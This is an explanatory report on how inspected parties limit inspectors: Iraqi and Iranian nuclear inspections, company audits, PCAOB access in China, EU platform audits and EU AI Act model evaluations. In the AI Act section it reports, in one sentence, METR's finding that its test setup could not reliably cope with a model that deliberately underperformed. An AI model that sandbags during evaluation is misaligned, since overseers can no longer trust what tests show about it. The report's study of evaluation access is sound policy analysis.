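Iraq tried to exclude inspectors by nationality. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In October 1997 Iraq ordered the commission's American staff to leave, accusing them of spying, and in November it expelled them. The commission withdrew most of its remaining inspectors instead of replacing the Americans with people of other nationalities, so Iraq could not have inspections on its own terms.

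Iraq had no right to choose its inspectors, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections after Iraq's defeat. When Iraq expelled the American inspectors, the Council condemned the expulsion and authorised a travel ban on the Iraqi officials responsible, while the United States built up its forces in the Gulf. Russia then mediated, and the American inspectors returned before the end of November. But a year later, Iraq stopped cooperating with the commission altogether.

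The NPT model would have made it easier for Iraq to exclude American inspectors. Each proposal gives the candidate's nationality, and a government does not have to explain an objection, so it can reject every American one at a time without announcing a ban. Each letter would look like an ordinary objection, though the Agency could detect the pattern.

### Protection for the state, and the problem of many small refusals

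Iraq's accusation had some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that United States intelligence had used the UN inspections as cover for spying. Nuclear inspectors also enter places of military and commercial interest. An inspected state often cannot prove that an inspector works for a foreign service, and by the time it could, the inspector would already have obtained the secrets. A right to object without evidence addresses that risk without weakening the inspection much, provided that an equally capable inspector can replace the one rejected.

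That condition fails when few people have the skill. Suppose a state has accepted 30 inspectors, nine of whom have long experience of enrichment plants (the numbers are invented). It rejects three of the nine, and the Agency replaces them with three competent people who have never worked in such a plant. After two more rounds, the state still has 30 inspectors but no enrichment specialists. Every refusal was lawful, yet the team can no longer do the most difficult part of the work.

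The clause on repeated refusals is meant for this situation, but it is hard to use. A state can space out its objections, or remove several people at once and argue that it has refused only once. The clause also refers to a state's refusal "to accept" a designation, so a state might argue that it does not cover inspectors it accepted and later dropped. And the Director General has to show that the refusals would harm inspections, although the experts best able to notice the harm may be the ones the state removed.

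Removing experienced inspectors may also make those who stay less willing to ask awkward questions, because they know the state can end their work in the country at any time. There is no evidence that this happened in Iran, but it would be difficult to detect.

Barring all objections would remove the state's protection against spies. A narrower change would be to judge refusals by their combined effect on the team's skills. A state could still reject anyone, but once the number of specialists fell below an agreed minimum, it would have to accept a replacement with comparable experience before its next rejection took effect. This would work only if the Agency had enough qualified replacements of enough nationalities.

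### Whether publicity or the Board changed Iran's conduct

Iran kept to its decision on the inspectors despite Grossi's public condemnation, the four governments' statement and the Board's resolution. Its only concession in those 14 months was the offer to consider four other inspectors. Pressure may have contributed, since the offer came a week before the Board adopted another resolution on Iran's cooperation. But Iran also had a new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, who had agreed to meet Grossi, and the two sides were discussing several other disputes at the same time.

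The Board never used its strongest powers to get the inspectors back. It did not declare their return essential and urgent, and it went to the Security Council in 2026 over other failures. Iraq gave way in 1997 because it faced a united Security Council and a military threat, and it had no legal case. Iran, by contrast, was exercising a right that the Agency acknowledged, and the Board had attached no penalty to using it.

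## Company audits: limits on evidence, changes of auditor and refused inspections

A listed company has less freedom to turn inspectors away than Iran had, because securities law requires it to publish accounts every year with an auditor's opinion. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and its managers can still withhold documents or look for another auditor. But auditing standards and disclosure rules make either step hard to hide from investors.

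### What the auditor does when managers withhold evidence

An international board writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt, sometimes with additions. ISA 705 covers the cases in which an auditor cannot give a clean opinion. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the version published by South Africa's audit regulator, sets out what happens when managers impose a limit after the auditor has accepted the job:

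1. If the limit is likely to prevent a clean opinion, the auditor asks management to remove it.
2. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people charged with governance, normally the board of directors. This step drops out if the board consists entirely of managers.
3. The auditor looks for other evidence. An auditor barred from watching a stock count might, for instance, count the stock later and work backwards through sales and delivery records.
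4. If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor decides how wrong the accounts could be, and then qualifies the opinion, withdraws, or disclaims an opinion.

The Irish regulator's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), keeps the same steps.

The cause of a scope limitation does not affect the type of opinion. The auditor lacks evidence whether managers barred access to a warehouse, a fire destroyed the records, or the company appointed the auditor too late to watch the stock count. If managers imposed the limit, however, the auditor may also have to reconsider the risk of fraud and whether to keep the client.

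If the auditor finds enough other evidence, there is no scope limitation, and ISA 705 does not require the auditor's report to mention the obstruction. Investors may therefore never learn that managers locked the warehouse. A chemical weapons inspection report, by contrast, must mention any refusal to admit an observer.

### Two tests: material and pervasive

In step 4 the auditor applies two tests to the errors that the missing evidence might conceal. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. ISA 705 defines a pervasive effect as one that, in the auditor's judgement, meets any of these conditions:

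- It is not confined to particular items in the accounts.
- It is confined to particular items, but they could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts.
- It concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

An invented company has assets of €100 million and a yearly profit of €8 million before tax. Its auditor treats errors above 5% of profit, or €400,000, as material, which is a common rule of thumb that the ISAs do not prescribe. The auditor finds no other problems in the accounts.

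| What managers block | Amount the auditor cannot check | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter asking one customer to confirm a debt | €0.2 million | Not material | Clean opinion |
| The stock count at one warehouse | €2 million | Material, but confined to one item | Qualified opinion |
| All the records of the main subsidiary | €70 million | Material and pervasive | Withdrawal or disclaimer |

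The auditor needs to show only that the accounts could be wrong by €2 million, a quarter of the year's profit, not that the stock is missing. Managers therefore gain nothing by insisting that the warehouse is full.

The sample reports in ISA 705 include two cases of denied access. In one, the auditor could not examine a foreign company in which the client held a stake, and gave a qualified opinion. In the other, the auditor was denied access to an investment that made up more than 90% of the group's net assets, and disclaimed an opinion. The standard sets no percentage above which an auditor must disclaim, so one who is anxious to keep a client has some room to choose the milder qualified opinion.

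### Fixed wording, and no veto for the company

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of a matter they could not check. When the auditor has found an actual error, the phrase is "except for the effects", so a trained reader can tell from the word "possible" that evidence was missing. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and reports having been "engaged to audit" the accounts instead of having audited them. An adverse opinion means that the auditor had enough evidence and concluded that the accounts are wrong in a material and pervasive way.

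ISA 705 also limits how far auditors can soften the message. The auditor must state the type of opinion in a heading and give the reasons for the lack of evidence in the section below. The European Union has since placed a similar duty to explain missing evidence on auditors of large online platforms. ISA 705 does not allow phrases such as "subject to" because they are too weak. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not add a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. The auditor normally may not discuss other important audit matters there either, because that could make the accounts look more credible than they are.

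The board learns of the planned wording before publication and can correct facts or supply missing documents. It has no right to approve the wording, so the auditor's version stands if the two sides still disagree.

### Limits written into the contract

Managers could try to avoid a disclaimer by agreeing the limits beforehand. IAASA's *ISA 210* (2026), the standard on the terms of an audit, addresses this by requiring management to accept responsibility for giving the auditor all relevant information it knows of, any further information the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff.

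If the proposed terms contain a limit that the auditor believes would lead to a disclaimer, the auditor must decline the engagement, unless the law requires the auditor to take it. The text published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) contains the same rule. The rule does not apply to a narrower limit that would lead only to a qualified opinion.

The rule in ISA 210 does not require an auditor to announce that it turned the work down, so a company could privately approach one firm after another until one accepted. The company would still need an audit opinion by the filing deadline, and investors would notice if none appeared, because every listed company must have one.

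### What a limited audit costs an American company

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow American standards, which use the same types of opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, is stricter than ISA 705 about accepting them. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer does not meet its rules, whatever the reason. If the auditor qualifies the opinion because the scope of the audit was limited, SEC staff find that the company has not had the required audit. The staff allow rare exceptions, but the company must request a waiver before filing.

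In the invented example, the company that kept its auditor out of one warehouse could publish its accounts with a qualified opinion under the ISAs, but the SEC would treat the filing as substantially deficient and late. A company that files late can lose the use of a short registration form for selling new securities, and of another for issuing shares to employees.

The penalty makes publicly reported limits on evidence rare. Managers who understand it have a strong reason to let the auditor into the warehouse, and an auditor who mentions a possible disclaimer has considerable bargaining power. Published reports understate how often managers try to withhold evidence, because they mostly show the disputes that the auditor and the company failed to settle in private.

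### Replacing the auditor

An auditor who withdraws under step 4 could leave without the public knowing, because ISA 705 does not require public notice. Before leaving, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that would have led to a modified opinion. ISA 705 adds that national law may also require the auditor to inform regulators or the owners. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete the work as far as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain why, and then withdraw.

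American securities law requires a public notice. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, a listed company must report a change of auditor within four business days. Item 304 of Regulation S-K specifies the contents:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and on what date
- whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision
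- whether the auditor's reports for the last two years contained an adverse opinion, a disclaimer, a qualification or another modification
- any disagreement in that period that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it

Disputes about audit scope count as disagreements, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. Under the SEC manual, a company must report a disagreement even if the auditor was eventually satisfied, so managers cannot avoid reporting it by giving way shortly before the auditor leaves. Item 304 also covers "reportable events", such as when an auditor warns that it can no longer rely on what management tells it, or says it needs to widen the audit but leaves before it can.

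The company writes this account and has an interest in making the change look routine, so it must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees, and file the letter publicly. Auditors sometimes decline to write one, in which case the company should disclose the refusal, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2008). If the company later amends its account, it must file a new letter.

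The letter matters because an auditor owes the client confidentiality and might otherwise have no safe way to contradict the client in public. But the letter responds to what the company wrote, and an auditor who fears a lawsuit can limit it to one sentence. The rule therefore helps investors check the company's account but does not give them a full record of what the auditor saw.

### How investors responded to one resignation

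Investors can react strongly when an auditor resigns. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, on 24 October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on representations from management and the board's audit committee. The company disclosed the resignation four business days later, on 30 October, and its shares fell by about a third that day.

The fall is a fair measure of how much the disclosure surprised investors, since the price already reflected a short seller's accusations in August and a delayed annual report, but it does not establish that the auditor was right. A special committee set up by the board reported in December that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. In February 2025 a new auditor gave a clean opinion on the accounts but an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls.

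One company's case cannot show how investors react on average to a change of auditor. Ernst & Young's explanation was unusually blunt. Companies also change auditors over fees, after mergers or because they have outgrown a small firm. If a filing reports such a change with no disagreement, and a letter from the auditor confirms this, investors have little reason to sell.

### China's refusal of American inspections

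The disclosure rules help investors only if the auditor is competent and honest. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks this by inspecting the firms that audit listed companies, including firms abroad. For years China blocked full inspections of firms in the mainland and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese law also barred people from handing securities documents to foreign regulators without official approval.

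Here a government refused inspections on behalf of the audit firms. The refusal covered every firm in the territory, so investors could not use it to tell a sound Chinese company from a fraudulent one. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $300 million.

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms, as the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains. The SEC must then act against listed companies that use the affected firms. The original version required a ban on trading those companies' securities in the United States after three consecutive years without complete access, according to the legal publisher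 CCH.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions taken by the Chinese authorities. In *Statement on the PCAOB's Actions*, the SEC's chair, Gensler (2021), said the SEC would identify each year the companies that had used uninspected auditors and risked a ban. Both the refusal and the companies affected by it would therefore be public.

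The main objection to the Act is that it penalised companies for a decision that belonged to their government. A company with honest accounts could lose its American listing, and it could not hand over its auditor's papers without risking a breach of Chinese law. The argument for the Act is that the PCAOB had no direct power over Beijing, while Chinese companies that wanted American capital could press their government to give way.

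### The 2022 agreement and the first findings

The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on access on 26 August 2022. American staff then tested it on site in Hong Kong from September to November, according to the National Law Review. They applied three criteria:

- The PCAOB alone chose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Inspectors saw complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and could keep what they needed.
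- They could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The business news site TMTPost reported that the PCAOB selected KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong for inspection without consulting the Chinese government. China therefore had no equivalent of Iran's right to reject individual inspectors and could not choose which files the inspectors saw.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and withdrew the previous year's determinations. The withdrawal reset the count towards a ban and potentially spared hundreds of Chinese companies from delisting, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

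SEC commissioner Jaime Lizárraga responded by urging Congress to shorten the period before delisting from three years to two (Sherry, 2022). Congress did so the same month. Without the reset, the shorter deadline would have brought the first possible bans forward from 2024 to 2023. A new refusal would now lead to the penalty a year sooner.

The PCAOB credits the Act with securing access. It has an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports the claim. Negotiations had failed for years, and China agreed within nine months of a determination that started a countdown. The threat may also have led five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, to announce two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, though they cited cost and low trading volumes. Once a company leaves the American market and ends its registration there,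 the PCAOB can no longer inspect its future audits.

The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms on 10 May 2023 (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). Inspectors had reviewed four audits at each firm. They found serious deficiencies in all four at KPMG Huazhen and in three at PwC Hong Kong, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions.

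Seven out of eight is a very high rate, but it cannot be applied to all Chinese audits because the PCAOB does not choose its files at random. The PCAOB's chair said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts are wrong. Investors could not check which companies were involved because the published reports do not name them. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million.

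The agreement was still in effect in October 2026, although Washington was examining it more closely. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China that month, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the Chinese securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). If China blocked access to the files again, the PCAOB would have to issue a new determination, and companies that used the affected auditors for two consecutive years could face a trading ban.

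## The EU Digital Services Act: audits that must explain what could not be checked

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must explain in the report anything it could not check. In the first two rounds of audits, the most prominent gaps arose where auditors declined to give a view on matters already under investigation by the European Commission, which enforces the Act on these platforms.

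The audit rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission brought their number to 28 when it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Choosing the auditor

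The platform selects and pays its own auditor, and no regulator has to approve the choice. Article 37 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, sets these conditions for the auditor:

- It has not sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and promises not to do so in the 12 months after the audit.
- It has not audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
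- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of professional ethics.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules and requires the platform to check these conditions before it selects an auditor. The platform is therefore the first to judge its own auditor's independence, but the auditor must attach supporting documents to its report so that regulators can check later. An auditor may still sell the platform unrelated services or audit its financial accounts.

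### What the platform must hand over

Article 37 requires the platform to give auditors all relevant data, admit them to its premises and answer their questions. It has no exception for trade secrets or users' privacy. Instead, auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and that duty must not hinder the audit.

Under the Delegated Regulation, the platform must first send the auditor a description of its internal controls, any risk analysis it has done, and an explanation of how its algorithms work together. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to its computer systems, testing environments and staff without undue delay. The duty extends to subcontractors, such as a firm that moderates posts for the platform.

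The platform and the auditor must also sign an agreement that lists the obligations under audit, the procedure for requesting data and a way to settle disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to the report and discloses any changes to it, so regulators would see any limit on access that the platform wrote into it.

Auditors need to do more than review documents when they assess algorithms. A recommender system, for instance, can show two users of the same app very different material. Auditors must run tests wherever they reasonably doubt what the platform has told them, or think tests necessary for another reason. The Delegated Regulation suggests that they reproduce the platform's accuracy figures, run the system in a simulated environment, or collect data from the live service. They choose their own samples, which should reflect personalisation and groups such as minors, since a sample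 of adults' accounts would reveal little about what a platform recommends to a 14-year-old.

### Recording obstruction and missing evidence

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, which the Delegated Regulation defines as high but not absolute, the report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. Auditors often call the lack of a conclusion a disclaimer, as in company audits.

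The DSA is stricter about obstruction than company auditing is. An auditor of company accounts who is refused entry to a warehouse need not report the refusal if they can count the stock another way. A platform's auditor must assess whether the platform cooperated with the current audit, because cooperation is itself one of the audited obligations. Serious obstruction should therefore lead to a negative conclusion on that obligation, and so to a negative overall opinion, even if the auditor found the evidence elsewhere. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. However, the platform pays the auditor that would have to report the obstruction.

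### Two audits of X

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has had two auditors, and their reports treat missing evidence very differently. The accounting firm BDO examined the period from August 2024 to June 2025. In BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), 51 of 75 obligations received a positive conclusion, with or without comments. For another 14, nothing had happened that would put X's procedures into practice, so BDO assessed only their design. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten:

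| Obligations | Subject |
|---|---|
| 16.5 and 16.6 | Deciding on reports of illegal content, and telling the person who made the report |
| 25.1 | Deceptive design |
| 34.1 and 34.2 | Assessing systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children |
| 35.1 | Reducing those risks |
| 39.1 to 39.3 | Keeping a public archive of advertisements |
| 40.12 | Giving researchers access to public data |

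The Commission had opened formal proceedings on all ten. BDO said it could not identify every risk or design suitable tests because it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons or criteria behind the proceedings. It described this as a circumstance beyond X's control and did not accuse X of withholding anything. It reached no negative conclusion on any obligation, including the duty to cooperate.

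Even so, BDO labelled its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)". It wrote that the opinion would have been positive with comments if not for the ten gaps. The Delegated Regulation reserves a negative opinion for cases with at least one negative conclusion, and BDO reached none. The label makes missing evidence look like a proven breach. The fixed wording of company audits prevents this confusion, but here readers must consult the explanation to learn what happened.

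FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round in 2024, had the same problem but did reach conclusions. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, reports that FTI's findings on the two duties to assess and reduce systemic risks were partly negative. FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined the effects of its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation. X said that it had assessed data-related risks separately but did not produce the document. FTI also gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the records behind its risk assessment, because it could not verify that X had kept or even created them. Readers can learn more about X from these gaps than from BDO's, since the missing documents were X's own.

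### Results across the platforms

Albert reports that auditors in the first round disclaimed an opinion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations, the reason BDO later gave for withholding a conclusion.

In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports received a negative overall opinion, according to figures in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Only Stripchat's was fully positive, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. But only 6% of the underlying conclusions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier, by the count of KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself. One failure among dozens of obligations is enough for a negative overall opinion. X also received a negative opinion, although its auditor had found no failures.

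The fall in negative conclusions may reflect steady improvement, as KPMG says, but it can also come from a change of auditor or from auditors withholding judgement, as happened at X. Obligation 16.5 had the most negative conclusions, with 43% of reports negative, and was one of the ten that BDO left open.

By 1 December 2026 the platforms had published only some of the third round's reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one in which FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had declined to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would drive users to less safe alternatives, and FTI rejected that argument.

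### What the public version may leave out

The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Under Article 42, it may first remove information if publishing it might disclose confidential information about the company or its users, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security, or harm users. The platform must still send the complete report and its reasons for each removal to the Commission and the national regulator in its home country, but it does not have to publish those reasons.

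Some redactions are minor, such as the names of the audit team in the public copy of FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), on X. The four grounds for redaction could also cover a technical description that readers need to judge the auditor's tests. They would rarely justify deleting the fact that the auditor could not check an obligation, because that fact seldom reveals a secret. However, the platform first decides what to redact, and only the regulators can compare the public and full versions.

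When a journalist asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment, it refused to examine whether it could release the report, presuming that disclosure could damage X's commercial interests and the investigation. It later gave the need to protect the independent audit as a further reason. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found that this refusal was maladministration.

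### Access for outside researchers

Article 40 gives researchers a separate way to study the platforms. To get data that is not public, a researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The Coordinator in the platform's home country makes the final decision. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

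If the application succeeds, the Coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on one of two grounds:

- It does not have access to the data.
- Giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

The platform has to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The Coordinator decides within 15 days. A platform could argue that exporting its recommender logs would expose trade secrets, and offer to let the researcher analyse them on a secure computer at the platform's offices. The Coordinator could accept that offer or insist on the original request. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, nobody is responsible for settling access disputes during the inspection.

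Researchers who want only public data, such as posts and view counts, do not need a Coordinator to vet them. Article 40.12 requires the platform to give eligible researchers access without undue delay. In practice, researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether they qualify. The known disputes have arisen from this process.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had breached the Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting the data independently, for instance with automated tools, and the Commission found that X's application process put up unnecessary barriers. The other breaches were the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, which users could buy, and a defective advertising archive. The fine covers all three breaches, so it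 does not show how much X was fined for obstructing researchers.

X then had to submit a plan for the archive and for researchers' access, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to its announcement *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had also failed to give researchers adequate access, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The findings were that the platforms' procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

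### Why auditors stayed silent on X's breaches

BDO left ten obligations open in its report, which is dated three months before X was fined. Five of them concern the three subjects of the decision against X. For those five, the audit gave regulators no independent finding, and readers learned only that the Commission was investigating, which it had already announced.

BDO was following the position of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act allows disclaimers on this ground. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

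The auditors' argument is strongest for systemic risks, because the Act does not specify how thorough a risk assessment must be and the Commission might apply a standard that no auditor could have predicted. The argument is weaker for narrower duties. The advertising archive must be public, for example, so an auditor can search it for missing entries without seeing the Commission's files. FTI's audit also shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation, although those conclusions may not all have been correct.

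Auditors lack a settled method even where no investigation is under way. Under the Delegated Regulation, they base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. They may criticise a weak benchmark, but if the platform meets it, the outcome can still be positive with comments. Albert found that most first-round auditors checked only that procedures and paperwork existed. For example, when a platform had no clear rule on which new features needed a risk assessment before launch, they recommended clearer policies but did not say whether a particular feature should have been assessed.

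Platforms also choose their own auditors, which adds to the problem. After FTI's critical report, X declined to carry out its recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's. It then hired BDO. Albert reads this as replacing an inconvenient auditor with one that X could expect to withhold its opinion. Platforms can have innocent reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it. Of the 19 platforms in the first two rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and Pornhub kept FTI after a negative finding. Auditor shopping therefore looks uncommon so far, although most platforms had received mild reports on systemic risk and had little reason to shop.

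Unlike the American rules for listed companies, neither Article 37 nor the Delegated Regulation requires a platform to report its disagreements with an auditor it replaces, so X did not have to explain the change. The Commission can partly answer these criticisms. It describes audits in the Delegated Regulation as one of several sources for regulators, and its own investigators established the breaches at X without a conclusion from BDO. But the public and researchers without access to the platform's data have fewer other sources.

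The Commission is evaluating the whole Act and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). OpenAI must comply with the additional duties for ChatGPT, including audits, from January 2027, and the auditor it chooses has a year from then to complete the first report.

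## The EU AI Act: official model evaluations and the choice of outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. Outsiders can check these models in two ways. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer has no right to refuse. Developers of the most powerful models can also choose their own evaluators under a voluntary code of practice, which leaves them far more control.

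### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online copy of the provision, gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- The AI Office wants to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, and the documents and information it has already requested are not enough.
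- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel.

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance through cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

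Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Neither step needs the developer's consent. The request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

### Access to weights, servers and internal tools

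Article 92 mentions access through an API, which lets other software query a model, and through other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left room for a long legal dispute over what access a developer had to give. The Commission published a more detailed draft regulation on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

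The final version keeps the broad access of the draft. The Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights just to check a copyright policy. But the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the work. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which prevents a developer from granting access but responding too slowly for anyone to finish a test.

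The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the tests secret from the developer. But Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs as a safeguard, and without them a developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights. The regulation leaves the Commission to weigh secrecy against security. One solution would be for the Commission to keep the logs itself.

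### Who picks the experts, and whether a developer can object

The Commission chooses the experts. It can invite applications and keep suitable candidates on a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement.

When judging a candidate's independence, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer concerned or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically excludes a candidate, so the Commission could appoint someone who had recently worked for a competitor. That person would have to declare the interest, keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols.

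A developer may send the Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert, but it has no veto. The observations must concern the qualities the Act requires, such as competence and independence. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert lacks them. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection, and it does not require anyone to publish the objection.

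This is nearly the opposite of the nuclear rules, under which Iran could remove experienced inspectors without giving a reason. An AI developer has to give a reason, prove it and accept the Commission's decision. The burden of proof is heavy enough that a developer with good but inconclusive evidence that an expert was helping a rival might have to keep working with that person.

The regulation also makes no exception for requests from foreign governments. If the White House asked a developer to withhold a model from the Commission, as it reportedly did with British testers, the developer would have to defy either the White House or the Commission.

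### What a refusal costs

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to give access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum is 6% of turnover.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, so a developer gains little by stalling.

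A fine would not give evaluators access to the model, however, and a rich developer might prefer to pay. Penalties that grow until the developer complies would deter this better. The regulation mentions such "periodic penalty payments" when it sets time limits, but neither it nor the Act specifies when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be.

The Commission can act faster through interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the EU market. To use them, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A refusal could provide the evidence of a breach, because developers are legally obliged to give access. The urgent risk would be harder to show, since the Commission may have wanted access to find out how dangerous the model was.

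The Commission would have a record of a refusal, but the regulation does not require it to disclose the refusal publicly, or even to announce that it is evaluating a model. Outsiders might learn of a refusal only if the Commission chose to announce proceedings or a fine.

### What civil society wanted changed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported the broad access in the draft. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cited METR's April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model as an example of what evaluators can miss with shallow access. METR had reported that its setup could not reliably cope with a model that deliberately underperformed.

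The institute also asked for changes, few of which the Commission made:

| The institute's request | The adopted regulation |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Included |
| The Commission must dismiss an expert whose independence is compromised | The Commission may do so |
| For 12 months afterwards, experts may not take jobs with developers | Not included |
| Interim measures should remain possible after proceedings open | Only before proceedings open |
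| The Commission must publish a summary of its findings | Not included |
| Evaluations should last longer for complex or risky models | No rule on length |
| Access should cover versions of the model without safeguards | Not named, though the ban on constraints may cover them |

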